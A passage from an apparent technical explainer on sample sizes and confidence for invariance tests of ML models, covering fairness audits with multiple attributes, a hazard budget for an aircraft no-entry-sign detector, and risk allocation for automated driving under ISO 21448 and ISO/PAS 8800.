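| 4 | 9,200 | 99.7% | 88% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 99.9% | 96% |

With about three and a half times as many pairs, the good model is almost certain to pass instead of almost certain to fail, and the protection against false passes stays the same. But a model at half the permitted rate would pass each of the largest tests only 57% of the time and would practically never pass all 50.

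Testing the average violation rate across attributes would take far fewer pairs. The tester could pick an attribute at random for each one and run 2,995 in total. However, a model that changes 4% of its decisions because of religion and none because of the other 49 attributes has an average rate of 0.08%, which is within the limit. The average can therefore support a claim about the model's overall behavior but not about each protected group.

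DiscrimEval is too small for any of these demonstrations. Even if changing an attribute flipped none of the 70 decisions, and those decisions were a random sample of the ones that matter, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate would be 4.2%. The dataset is useful for finding large effects, but demonstrating a low violation rate takes thousands of different cases.

### Attributes chosen after seeing the results

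A developer whose model fails on three of 50 attributes might decide that those three were never essential and release it because the other 47 passed. This changes the rule from "every attribute must pass" to "report whichever passed", which requires the larger sample and a correction that counts all 50 attributes, including the three dropped. The FDA asks drug companies to specify their measures and analyses in advance for this reason. If an unforeseen multiple-testing problem arises, EMEA recommends a conservative method such as Bonferroni.

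Picking out the attribute with the most violations also tends to overstate its violation rate. Suppose a model has a true violation rate of 0.1% for each of 50 attributes, and the tester runs 1,000 independent pairs for each. Each attribute should show one violation on average, but the chance that at least one shows four or more is about 62%. An auditor who reports only that attribute would report at least four times the true rate. Testing the chosen attribute again on a fresh sample removes the bias. Results from Themis's pruned search for sets of loan attributes also need a fresh sample, because the search uses earlier results to decide which sets to test next.

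If a model approved a loan for one applicant and refused it for an otherwise identical one, that violation is real regardless of how many attributes the auditor tested to find it. The FDA treats unplanned findings similarly. It is unlikely to accept a conclusion based only on an exploratory subgroup analysis, but it still expects companies to assess and report signs of harm in that subgroup. In an invariance test, an unexpected group of violations is a good reason to add the attribute involved to the next planned test.

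### Retesting after a repair

When a model fails, its developer will usually repair it and test it again. The new test needs fresh pairs, because the developer may have fitted the repair to the old ones. Tamkin and colleagues tried ten additions to the prompt to reduce discrimination, testing them all on the same 70 decisions. Two of the best, which told the model that considering protected characteristics was illegal or would have legal consequences, reduced the average size of the discrimination scores to about 0.15. Picking the best of ten probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, but it may make the 0.15 slightly optimistic. A score of that size still moves a 50% chance to 54%.

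The developer should normally retest every attribute, not just the ones that failed, because retraining can introduce new violations, as the differences between the copies of ALBERT suggest. Earlier passes remain valid only if the repair cannot affect the other attributes. For example, if the repair is software that deletes mentions of religion from an application before it reaches the model, tests on applications that never mentioned religion remain valid.

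Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee here just as they do for a single attribute. Five successive versions, each just above the limit on one attribute and perfect on the rest, have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false pass at 95% confidence. The tester can keep the total chance within 5% by dividing that 5% among the attempts in advance, for example by giving the first attempt half of it and each later attempt half as much as the one before.

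| Attempt | Permitted chance of a false pass | Pairs per attribute, zero-failure test at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3,688 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 4,380 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 5,073 |

These chances add up to at most 5%, however many versions the developer submits. Because every attribute has to pass at each attempt, the numbers are the same for one attribute as for 50. Each further attempt needs about 693 more pairs per attribute than the last, which is modest work compared with retraining a model.

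## Aircraft runway-sign detection: from a hazard budget to an error rate per image

The examples so far don't explain why a permitted violation rate should be 0.1% rather than 1%. Aviation engineers derive permitted failure rates by limiting how often a dangerous event may happen, then dividing that limit among the parts of the aircraft. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies this method to a neural network that looks for no-entry signs at airports, and arrives at a limit on the share of images in which the network may miss a sign. The paper doesn't cover invariance tests, but a tester can extend its method to them.

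### The braking system and its hazard budget

A camera on the front of the aircraft films the taxiway. The network examines each image for a no-entry sign, and ordinary software checks whether it found one in enough images. If so, a controller warns the crew. Pai adapted the system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The system can also brake by itself, but Pai considers only the warning.

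Engineers first classify each possible failure by severity. The severity determines the highest acceptable average rate of that failure, a hazard target that aviation calls a quantitative safety objective. Pilots still watch for signs themselves, so the sign-detection warning is extra protection for a distracted crew, and its failure counts as minor. The objective for a minor failure is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

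The rating depends on how the aircraft uses the network's output. According to *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a similar network's failures are minor if it only informs the pilot. If its output helps an autonomous system control the aircraft, the same task can require one of aviation's two strictest levels of development.

The next step uses a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine to cause a failure of the whole. The chain of limits is as follows:

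1. The warning function may fail at most 10⁻³ times per flight hour.
2. The fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the learned component, meaning the network and the software immediately around it. With an average flight of four hours, this is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the limit for the whole function.
3. An average flight passes two no-entry signs, which halves the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Pai states the result per taxi operation, but the last step divides the budget between two signs. The figure is therefore in effect a limit per encounter, and the component may miss at most one in 5,000 of the signs it encounters.

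These budgets come from Dmitriev and colleagues, but Pai corrects their fault tree, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. A warning can also be missing because the network failed to detect the sign, even when all the equipment is working.

Allocating a failure probability to software is a departure from normal practice. Aviation rules set such probabilities for hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. Software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so the rules instead prescribe how carefully engineers must develop it. A trained network is just as repeatable. Pai therefore takes the probability from the inputs:

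Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over every input x that the network gets wrong

The failure rate therefore depends on both the network and its operational profile. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, make a similar case for probabilistic targets, because learned components are likely to keep some systematic faults and statistical tests can estimate how often those faults will matter in use.

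Pai expects aviation rules to require such allocations, but the industry has not finished the relevant standard, which SAE International and EUROCAE are developing jointly for machine learning in aircraft. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. *GURU* (November 2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, describes the standard as still in development.

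### From the budget to a miss rate per image

The component bases each decision on 12 images. Pai takes this number from the earlier design without repeating its derivation, but the published figures make it plausible. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 m away. At the top taxiing speed of 15.43 m/s, the aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 15.43²/(2 × 6) ≈ 20 m. That leaves 19 m, which the aircraft covers in about 1.2 seconds, enough time for 12 images at ten per second.

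The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. Let q be the probability of a miss in one image. If misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives

Pr(missed sign) = Σ [12! / (i! (12 − i)!)] · qⁱ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

At q = 0.124, the term for exactly seven misses is 1.84 × 10⁻⁴, and the other five terms add 0.17 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, so Pai's tolerable miss rate of 0.124 is correct. A network can miss the sign in about one image in eight while the component misses only about one sign in 5,000.

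The number of detections required for confirmation changes the result considerably. The last column below also assumes an invented error rate, with the network wrongly detecting a sign in 5% of images without one, again independently.

| Detections required | Tolerable miss rate per image | False confirmations per million sequences without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.124 | 11 |
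| 5 of 12 | 0.173 | 184 |

(Pai reads slightly higher values from a graph for the first and last rows, 0.087 and 0.177.)

Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and used the Poisson distribution to calculate an allowed miss rate of 0.19. By the binomial formula, a detector with those settings would miss 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the target.

Pai chooses six detections and sets the requirement at 0.1 instead of 0.124 to leave a margin. At 0.1, the formula gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ missed signs per encounter, a quarter of the target.

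Pai also limits the share of misses within any 12 images to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. This requirement needs a looser limit or different wording, because three misses in 12 exceed it, and a network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would have three or more in 11% of encounters.

The tolerable miss rate per image depends only weakly on the target. If the component could miss only one sign in 500,000, a limit 100 times stricter, the tolerable rate would fall by half, to about 0.06. The rate can be this high almost entirely because misses are assumed to be independent.

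### Where the 26,393 test images come from

To decide how many images a test of the miss rate needs, Pai turns to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a sample average is far from the true average:

Pr( |true rate − observed rate| > ε ) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of independent images. Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen bound δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

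The gap between the tolerable rate and the required rate is 0.124 − 0.1 = 0.024. Pai halves it for safety, which gives a tolerance ε of 0.012. If the network misses the sign in 10% of the test images, its true miss rate should be no higher than 0.112.

For δ, the highest accepted chance that the sample is misleading by more than ε, Pai uses 0.001 because the safety objective is of that order of magnitude. This is a weak reason, since δ concerns the reliability of the test and the objective concerns failures in flight. A confidence level of 99.9% is still a sensible choice for a safety test. With both values,

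n = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.601 / 0.000288 ≈ 26,392.02

which rounds up to 26,393.

Halving the tolerance quadruples the sample, so the safety factor of one half accounts for about three-quarters of these images. Without it, 6,599 would be enough. The inequality is also conservative because it holds for any bounded measurement, whatever its distribution. Pai notes that the normal approximation would give a smaller sample. For a miss rate near 0.1 and the same ε and δ, that approximation requires about 6,800 images.

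Hoeffding's inequality, like Bastani and colleagues' formula for loan decisions, works poorly for rare failures. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a car's stop-sign detector that must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to fail on at most 0.2% of images. By the exact binomial method, the detector passes if it has fewer than 149 failures in 100,000 images. For the same number of images and confidence, the one-sided Hoeffding margin is about 0.7 percentage points. This is larger than the 0.2% limit, so the detector would fail the test even if it made no mistakes.

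The inequality also assumes that the tester chose the network before drawing the images. It therefore applies to test images but not to training images, on which the network usually makes fewer errors than on new ones. The images must also be independent. If a tester collects 26,393 images in sequences of 12, one sequence per encounter, they come from only about 2,200 encounters. With a correlation of 0.5 between misses in the same encounter, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5, and the images carry as much information as about 4,060 independent ones.

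### Misses in consecutive images come together

Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false. The 12 images show the same scene moments apart, and the network has no memory or randomness that would make it respond differently to nearly identical inputs. Pai defends the assumption in two ways.

Meeting the requirement on single images doesn't guarantee that a network meets the safety objective. The requirement assumes random misses, and real behavior can lie between random misses and the worst case, in which the network is consistently wrong. Pai defends the assumption on the grounds that random misses lie between this worst case and the best case, in which the network is always right. Pai concludes that requirements based on random misses are the minimum needed, and that any component that meets them also meets the safety objective. The next table shows four invented networks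 that all miss the sign in 10% of images.

| How the misses are distributed | Signs missed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate everywhere | 0.005% | one quarter |
| 50% of images in 1% of encounters, 9.6% elsewhere | 0.39% | 20 times |
| 30% of images in 10% of encounters, 7.8% elsewhere | 0.39% | 19 times |
| Every image in 10% of encounters, none elsewhere | 10% | 500 times |

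All four satisfy the limit of 0.1 per image, but only the first meets the safety objective. Without any assumption about how misses cluster, the share of missed signs could be as high as 12q/7, which occurs when every missed sign has exactly seven missed images. Keeping this share below 2 × 10⁻⁴ would require a miss rate per image under 0.00012, about a thousandth of Pai's figure.

The better defense is that Pai uses the binomial model only to set requirements, and says that testers must verify the component with realistic, correlated images. One of the requirements is the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs, and testing that limit on whole encounters requires no assumption about consecutive images. The limit of 0.1 per image is then a useful target for the network's developers, but meeting it isn't evidence that the aircraft is safe.

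How strongly misses cluster depends on their cause. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the company Daedalean distinguish two cases in a joint report. Some errors come from an isolated quirk in the network's response, and changing a single pixel may be enough to correct them. These errors should be nearly independent from one image to the next. Others occur because the network had little training data for the situation or because the task is harder there, so an error in one image makes an error in the next more likely. The report recommends measuring performance separately in different parts of the operating conditions, because a good overall average can hide poor performance in one of them.

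For example, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimated how often an object detector finds the people in street images. Their estimate was 65% overall but 25% in fog at dawn or dusk. The second figure is very uncertain because only 22 cases fell into that category. They add that misses could also cluster within a category, such as among people in dark clothing at night.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) use the same binomial reasoning for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. They calculate that the detector must miss the vehicle in at least 14 of up to 55 images to cause a crash. They consider it reasonable to treat misses in different images as independent for typical vehicles, but a detector that misses an unusual vehicle once will probably keep missing it. The formula also strongly magnifies small changes in the rate per image. The upper limit on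 that rate was 0.067 in ordinary scenes and 0.110 in crowded ones, but the resulting limit on dangerous sequences was about 180 times higher for crowded scenes. The two rate limits differed mostly because the team had only 67 crowded images.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also found that the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the average detection rate did, in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%.

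Adding a second camera with the same network would not solve the problem, because both copies would tend to fail on the same signs. *GURU* describes a similar concern in nuclear control systems, where a software fault affects every identical copy at once and the usual defense is to use different designs.

### What an irrelevant feature may add

Invariance concerns misses caused by a change in an irrelevant feature, such as the background. A no-entry sign means the same thing in front of grass, a hangar or a construction fence, so the background should not affect whether the component confirms it. Pai leaves this kind of robustness to future work, but suggests dividing the tolerable error rate into one part for robustness failures and another for ordinary errors on new images. Applying that division to irrelevant features extends the paper's method.

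If the network's ordinary miss rate is 0.1 and the tolerable rate is 0.124, a feature that causes independent misses may raise that rate by at most 0.024. In practice the margin is half that, because the sample of 26,393 images establishes the ordinary rate only to within 0.012.

This limit applies to the net increase in misses, not to the flip rate. Let a be the share of images in which the network detects the sign originally but misses it after the change, and b the share in which it misses the sign originally but detects it after the change. The new miss rate is

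0.1 + a − b

With a = 5% and b = 4%, the label changes in 9% of images, but the miss rate rises only to 0.11. With a = 3% and b = 0, the label changes in 3% of images, but the miss rate of 0.13 exceeds the tolerable rate. A tester who compared these two networks by flip rate alone would rank the second higher, even though it has the higher miss rate.

But the 12 images in an encounter show much the same background. If a construction fence stands behind the sign, it's in all of them. If one encounter in ten has such a background, an average increase of 0.024 in the miss rate per image could come from an increase of 0.24 in those encounters alone, which would bring their miss rate to 0.34. Even if the misses within each encounter were otherwise independent, the component would then miss 0.74% of all signs, 37 times the target.

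In the extreme case, the background alone determines whether the network detects the sign, so it detects the sign in all 12 images or in none. Requiring six detections then offers no protection. The tester has to set the limit per encounter, where the total budget is 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs. If independent misses already account for 5 × 10⁻⁵, the background may add at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. If the background occurs in a tenth of encounters, it may cause the component to miss at most 0.15% of the signs in those encounters.

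### Testing whole encounters

A suitable counterfactual pair consists of a sequence of 12 images and a copy in which every image has the same change. The tester runs the complete component on both sequences and compares the final decisions.

Choosing a new background at random for each image would make the component look much safer than it is. Suppose the network always misses signs in front of one background in ten and never misses signs in front of the rest. If each image gets a random background, misses are independent at a rate of 0.1 and the component misses 0.005% of signs, but if the background stays the same throughout each sequence, it misses 10%.

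The zero-failure formula gives the number of encounters for a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0002) ≈ 14,978

If the component confirms the sign in all of about 15,000 independent changed sequences, the tester can claim it misses at most one sign in 5,000 under the changed conditions. The tester must count every missed sign in the changed sequences, including those the component also missed in the original sequences. To limit only the misses caused by the change, the tester can count the pairs in which the component confirms the sign in the original sequence but not in the changed copy. In this example, that limit is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the test takes about 20,000 pairs.

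If misses cluster completely within encounters, each encounter counts as only one independent image, so matching Pai's sample of 26,393 independent images would take 26,393 encounters. The encounter test needs only 15,000, although these contain 180,000 images. Most of the difference between the two encounter counts comes from the confidence level. At 99.9% confidence, the zero-failure test needs about 34,500 encounters.

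As in the tests of many attributes, allowing a few failures in a larger sample makes the test less likely to reject an acceptable component. A component that misses signs at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the rate Pai's requirement implies if misses are independent, passes the zero-failure test only 47% of the time. The same component passes about 95% of the time if the test allows up to five missed signs in about 52,600 encounters.

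At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters take 7,500 flights, but repeated flights past the same sign add little evidence. If a tester films 300 signs 50 times each and the background determines whether the component detects a sign, a pass shows only that the component misses fewer than about 1% of signs, a limit 50 times the target. Edited or simulated backgrounds can add variety, as long as the network responds to them as it does to real ones.

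A tester who knows how common a feature is can concentrate on the encounters that have it. If a background is present in a tenth of encounters, the tester needs about 2,000 pairs without a harmful change to show that the rate of harmful changes in those encounters is within the permitted 0.15%. This is the same saving as for the bank whose neural network decided only some of the applications. If the background is twice as common at another airport, the sample needs to be twice as large.

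Stricter safety objectives quickly make such tests impractical. Testing a limit 100 times lower would take about 1.5 million encounters. According to the binomial formula, halving the miss rate per image would be enough to meet that limit, but relying on the formula instead of the larger test requires strong evidence that misses don't cluster.

### Which violations use the budget

An invariance test usually counts every changed output as a violation, but for the hazard budget it matters whether the change makes the component miss a sign.

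| Sign present? | Decision on original | Decision on changed copy | Budget used by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | confirmed, 11 detections | confirmed, 7 detections | none |
| Yes | confirmed, 8 detections | not confirmed, 5 detections | missed signs |
| Yes | not confirmed | confirmed | none |
| No | no warning | warning | false alarms |
| No | warning | no warning | none |

In the first row, the network's output changes in at least four images, but the crew gets the same warning. The change is still worth recording because it leaves the component only two misses away from losing the sign. In the third row, the change helps, and the missed sign in the original counts against the component's ordinary error rate.

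Pai counts a detection only if the network labels the sign correctly and draws a correct box around it. A slight shift in the box also uses none of the budget as long as the box still counts as correct, but a box that shifts too far is a miss.

Researchers make similar distinctions for cars. Salay and colleagues separate hazardous misperceptions from benign ones. In their example with the stopped vehicle, they count only failures to detect the vehicle directly ahead as hazardous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) likewise treats a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside a defined region of the image. A tester who uses such a rule has to fix the region before the test, since it's easy to find a reason afterward to call a particular miss harmless.

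An error can also be harmless if the component flags its output as uncertain. Kläs and colleagues count a missed stop sign against the safety target only if the component gives no such warning. If a new background changes the output from "stop sign" to "no stop sign, but uncertain", the car can still respond cautiously. The change does not count against the budget for unwarned misses, provided the rest of the car acts on the warning.

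Errors on the safe side can also cause problems. If a harmless change to the scene triggers a false warning, the crew may brake unnecessarily, and EASA points out that stopping isn't always the safest response, for example on a runway. False alarms can also persist through a whole sequence of images. EASA's report with Daedalean shows a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed helicopters whose rotors rest on a part with a similar triangular shape. A network that makes this kind of mistake in one image will probably repeat it in the next 11, so requiring six detections would not remove the false alarm.

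Pai leaves false alarms out of the calculation by assuming that nothing in the scene resembles a no-entry sign, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. In the fault tree, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ covers both missed signs and false confirmations. If false confirmations accounted for half of that limit, the tolerable miss rate per image would fall from 0.124 to 0.111, even if misses were independent. For a network with a miss rate of 0.1, an irrelevant feature could then increase that rate by at most 0.011. The sample of 26,393 images would be too small to show that the increase was below 0.011, because its tolerance is 0.012.

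## Automated driving: what share of the accepted risk an irrelevant feature may use

Pai's limit for the airport sign detector starts from the failure rate that aviation rules set for each level of severity. For road vehicles, the manufacturer derives the accepted rate under ISO 21448, the international standard for vehicles that misjudge a situation without malfunctioning. Failures caused by irrelevant features, such as a construction fence beside the road, may account for only part of that rate.

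### From an accepted rate of harm to a test distance

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's method using automatic emergency braking as an example. The hazard is that the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and another car hits it from behind.

1. The manufacturer chooses a benchmark. In the standard's example, false braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause.
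2. Traffic statistics turn the benchmark into a number. Dividing the number of rear-end collisions in a year by the total distance driven gives a rate per kilometer, which a safety factor can tighten. The result is the acceptance criterion A, the highest accepted rate of harm.
3. The manufacturer chooses a test method and translates A into a validation target, which is the pass mark for that method.

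The acceptance rule is to accept the vehicle only if its rate of harm is below A with confidence 1 − α. If harmful events follow a Poisson distribution, a vehicle with rate A has none in d kilometers with probability e^(−Ad). A test drive without any such event must therefore cover

d = −ln(α) / A

This is the zero-failure formula with kilometers in place of pairs. For A = 10⁻⁷ per km and 95% confidence, d is about 30 million km.

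ISO 21448 requires no particular confidence level, and its example uses only 67%. At that level, a vehicle just above the limit would pass about one time in three. Betschinske and colleagues write that 99% confidence would require 4.6 times the distance. The formula gives 4.2 times when starting from 67% confidence, and 4.6 times when starting from 63%.

The example is stricter in another way, because it treats every false braking as a collision. The standard also lets manufacturers account for the chance that another car is close behind, that its driver cannot react in time, and that the crash is severe. If one false braking in 100 causes the harm in question, the accepted rate of false braking is 100A, and the test distance falls by a factor of 100.

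### Estimating a rate in parts

A manufacturer can also split the hazardous behavior itself into a trigger and a response:

rate of hazardous behavior = rate of triggers × Pr(hazardous behavior, given a trigger)

For false braking, the trigger is a wrong prediction that a collision is about to happen, and the response is the decision to brake. If wrong predictions are much more common than false braking, a short test drive is enough to estimate their rate. Recordings from older vehicles can help estimate the probability of braking, but only if the manufacturer shows that wrong predictions arise in the same way in both sets of data.

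Suppose the tester has an upper bound for each part, with confidence 1 − α₁ and 1 − α₂. The product of the bounds can be too low only if at least one bound is too low. The probability of that is at most α₁ + α₂, so the combined confidence is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). For example, two bounds with 97.5% confidence each give a product with at least 95% confidence. The errors in the two estimates don't need to be independent.

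The tester can avoid this loss by fixing a separate limit for each part in advance. Testing each part at 95% confidence then gives 95% confidence overall, as in joint claims over many attributes, because if the overall rate is too high, at least one part must exceed its limit. The sum α₁ + α₂ applies when the tester multiplies whatever bounds the data produce, or uses the first result to set the target for the second.

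### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles. Manufacturers use it with ISO 21448 and with ISO 26262, the standard for hardware and software faults. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 adds a step that allocates safety requirements to the AI system. The recommended sources for detailed requirements include these allocated requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

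The acceptance criterion has to come from elsewhere. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. According to the paper, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the vehicle's accepted risk into error rates for the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests this conversion for such systems but, in the paper's view, is vague about how to do it.

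Neither standard appears to set a numerical tolerance for invariance. Neither Werling and colleagues nor Betschinske and colleagues mention one, and a standard that leaves the confidence level open is unlikely to limit how much a network's output may change. ISO's draft of August 2024 has a section called "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", which suggests that ISO expects manufacturers to design their own thresholds. The specification has been due for revision since February 2026, so this could change.

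### A worked budget

Suppose a manufacturer allots 10⁻⁷ hazards per km to construction fences. The car passes one every 100 km, and one violation in 100 becomes hazardous. A violation here means that adding the fence makes the car's response to the whole encounter worse. If p is the violation rate, then

hazards per km = encounters per km × p × share of violations that are hazardous

10⁻⁷ = 0.01 × p × 0.01

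so the permitted violation rate is 0.001, or 0.1%. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure test takes 2,995 pairs, compared with about 30 million km for a direct test of the hazard rate.

So each pair replaces about 10,000 km of driving. Testing only encounters with fences accounts for a factor of 100, and counting all violations instead of only the hazardous ones accounts for another factor of 100. Collecting 2,995 encounters on the road would still take about 300,000 km, so most testers would add fences to recorded or simulated scenes.

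### When the other two factors are uncertain

The calculation treats the frequency of fences and the hazardous share as known, but the manufacturer has to estimate both. Suppose a test car passed 100 fences in 10,000 km, and engineers inserted violations into simulated encounters to see how many became hazardous. The tester divides the 5% error allowance into 1% for each of these estimates and 3% for the invariance test. The upper bound on the frequency is then 1.26 fences per 100 km.

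| Evidence on the hazardous share | Upper bound on the share | Permitted violation rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors known exactly | 1% | 0.100% | 2,995 |
| 100 hazards in 10,000 violations | 1.26% | 0.063% | about 5,500 |
| 10 hazards in 1,000 violations | 2.0% | 0.040% | about 8,800 |
| 1 hazard in 100 violations | 6.5% | 0.012% | about 28,500 |

The best estimate of the hazardous share is 1% in every row, but the number of pairs needed varies almost tenfold. The second-to-last row requires 900 more simulated violations than the last row, but nearly 20,000 fewer pairs.

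If the tester fixed limits of 1.25 fences per 100 km and a 2% hazardous share in advance, they could run all three tests at 95% confidence and would need 7,488 pairs. The data in the third row would meet both limits. The whole claim would have failed if the data had missed either one.

### Dividing the budget among features

If the same 10⁻⁷ has to cover 50 features that are equally common and equally dangerous, each gets 2 × 10⁻⁹. The permitted violation rate then falls to 0.002%, and each feature needs about 150,000 pairs, or 7.5 million in total. The confidence level needs no correction as long as every feature has to pass.

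Dividing the budget equally requires more test pairs than necessary when some features are much rarer than others. Let w be a feature's encounters per km multiplied by its hazardous share, and b its part of the budget. The zero-failure test takes about 3w/b pairs for each feature, and the total is smallest when each b is proportional to the square root of w. Suppose the car passes a fence every 100 km and an overturned sign every 10,000 km, with a hazardous share of 1% for both. Equal budgets require about 6,050 pairs in total. Giving the fence ten times as much budget as the sign reduces this to about 3,620.

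A manufacturer also has to reserve part of the vehicle's accepted risk for ordinary errors and for features that nobody thought to test.

### Very low rates and the limits of testing

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate the low failure rates required of the most critical software. Showing fewer than one failure per billion hours at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. Werling and colleagues describe a similar "approval trap" for cars, in which a company that builds the vehicle first and then tries to prove its safety by driving would need a large fleet and many years.

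The worked budget doesn't refute this objection. Testing the 2,995 pairs shows only that the violation rate is below 0.1%. The remaining factor of 10,000 comes from the other two estimates and the assumption that they can be multiplied. Butler and Finelli raised the same problem for backup software, where experiments can't establish that separately written versions fail independently at such low rates.

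An example from Werling and colleagues shows how much can depend on such an assumption. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times, respectively. If they fail independently, the estimated chance that the car doesn't brake is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching that estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops. Without assuming independence, 1,000 encounters in which no two misses coincided would show with 95% confidence only that joint failures occur less than 0.3% of the time, about 270 times the estimate. The researchers assume independence because the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar, which is a reasonable engineering argument, but the 1,000 encounters don't test it.

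### When multiplied averages hide dependence

Rain could make a network more sensitive to fences, and it could also make the network's mistakes more dangerous because the road is slippery. The next table shows a made-up example.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Violation rate | Hazardous share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 10% | 0.91% | 9.1% |
| Dry | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Average over encounters | | 0.10% | 1.0% |

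Multiplying the averages gives exactly the permitted 10⁻⁷ hazards per km. The true rate is 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, because most violations happen in the rain, where they are most dangerous.

The multiplication is valid if the last factor is the share of actually occurring violations that are hazardous, which is 8.3% here. But a passed zero-failure test provides no violations from which to estimate that share. Engineers who insert violations into randomly chosen encounters will measure a hazardous share of 1%.

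A tester can fix this by setting a separate limit for each condition. Giving 91% of the budget to rain and 9% to dry weather permits a violation rate of 0.1% in each. The test then needs 2,995 pairs from each condition, and this network would fail it in the rain. This works only for conditions that the tester knows about and can identify in the data.

### An uncertain operational profile

If fences become three times as common, the hazard rate triples even though the car hasn't changed. The permitted violation rate falls to 0.033%, and the test requires 8,986 pairs. This is a realistic concern, since *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists new roads and roadworks among the reasons that operating conditions change. A car can also influence its own exposure. If its software avoids busy roads, the car will encounter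 different situations from those in traffic statistics.

A manufacturer can plan for the highest frequency it expects in any region where it sells the car. It can also report the violation rate separately from the frequency, like a bank that publishes its flip rate for each income bracket. ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release, which would reveal a rise in the number of fences.

Changes in the kinds of fence are harder to allow for, because the violation rate is an average over them. Dong, Huang and colleagues address a similar problem for classifiers in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They assess how reliably the label stays the same within small regions of the input space, then weight these results by an estimate of how often the system will meet inputs from each region. New evidence about the operating conditions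 changes the weights, but the robustness results remain usable.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The probability that a particular model is acceptable depends on a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each violation rate was before the test. A confidence level doesn't give this probability.

The choice of prior can shorten a test without adding any evidence. For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per km, a flat prior requires 30 million km, the same distance as the formula in ISO 21448. Jeffreys' prior, a common default, reduces this to about 19 million km. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior unless a standard method emerges for including earlier knowledge.

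Conservative Bayesian inference asks engineers for only a limited statement of belief. As Zhao and colleagues explain, it considers every prior that fits the statement and reports the least favorable result. Suppose engineers believe with probability θ that the violation rate for fences is at most 0.01%. They want to show that it is at most 0.1%. The least favorable prior places all of θ at exactly 0.01% and the rest just above 0.1%. After n pairs without a violation, the probability that the model is acceptable is at least

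θ(0.9999)ⁿ / [θ(0.9999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.999)ⁿ]

| Belief before the test (θ) | Clean pairs needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Engineers who are initially undecided need slightly more pairs than the 2,995 of the ordinary test, but they get a more direct answer. Those who are already 95% sure need no test. The method is conservative about everything the engineers leave unstated, but it does not protect them if θ itself is too high.

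A high θ is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues consider the choice of priors for autonomous vehicles an open problem. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can significantly alter its behavior, so experience with an earlier version of the software may not apply to a new one.

This simple version also fails after a single violation. The least favorable prior then assigns probability θ to a violation rate of zero, which the violation rules out, so the guaranteed probability drops to zero. The engineers would have to add another belief, such as a lowest plausible violation rate.

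### Scenario-based testing and simulators

Many companies test cars on selected difficult scenarios instead of accumulating distance. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the result as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from normal operation:

θ = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ

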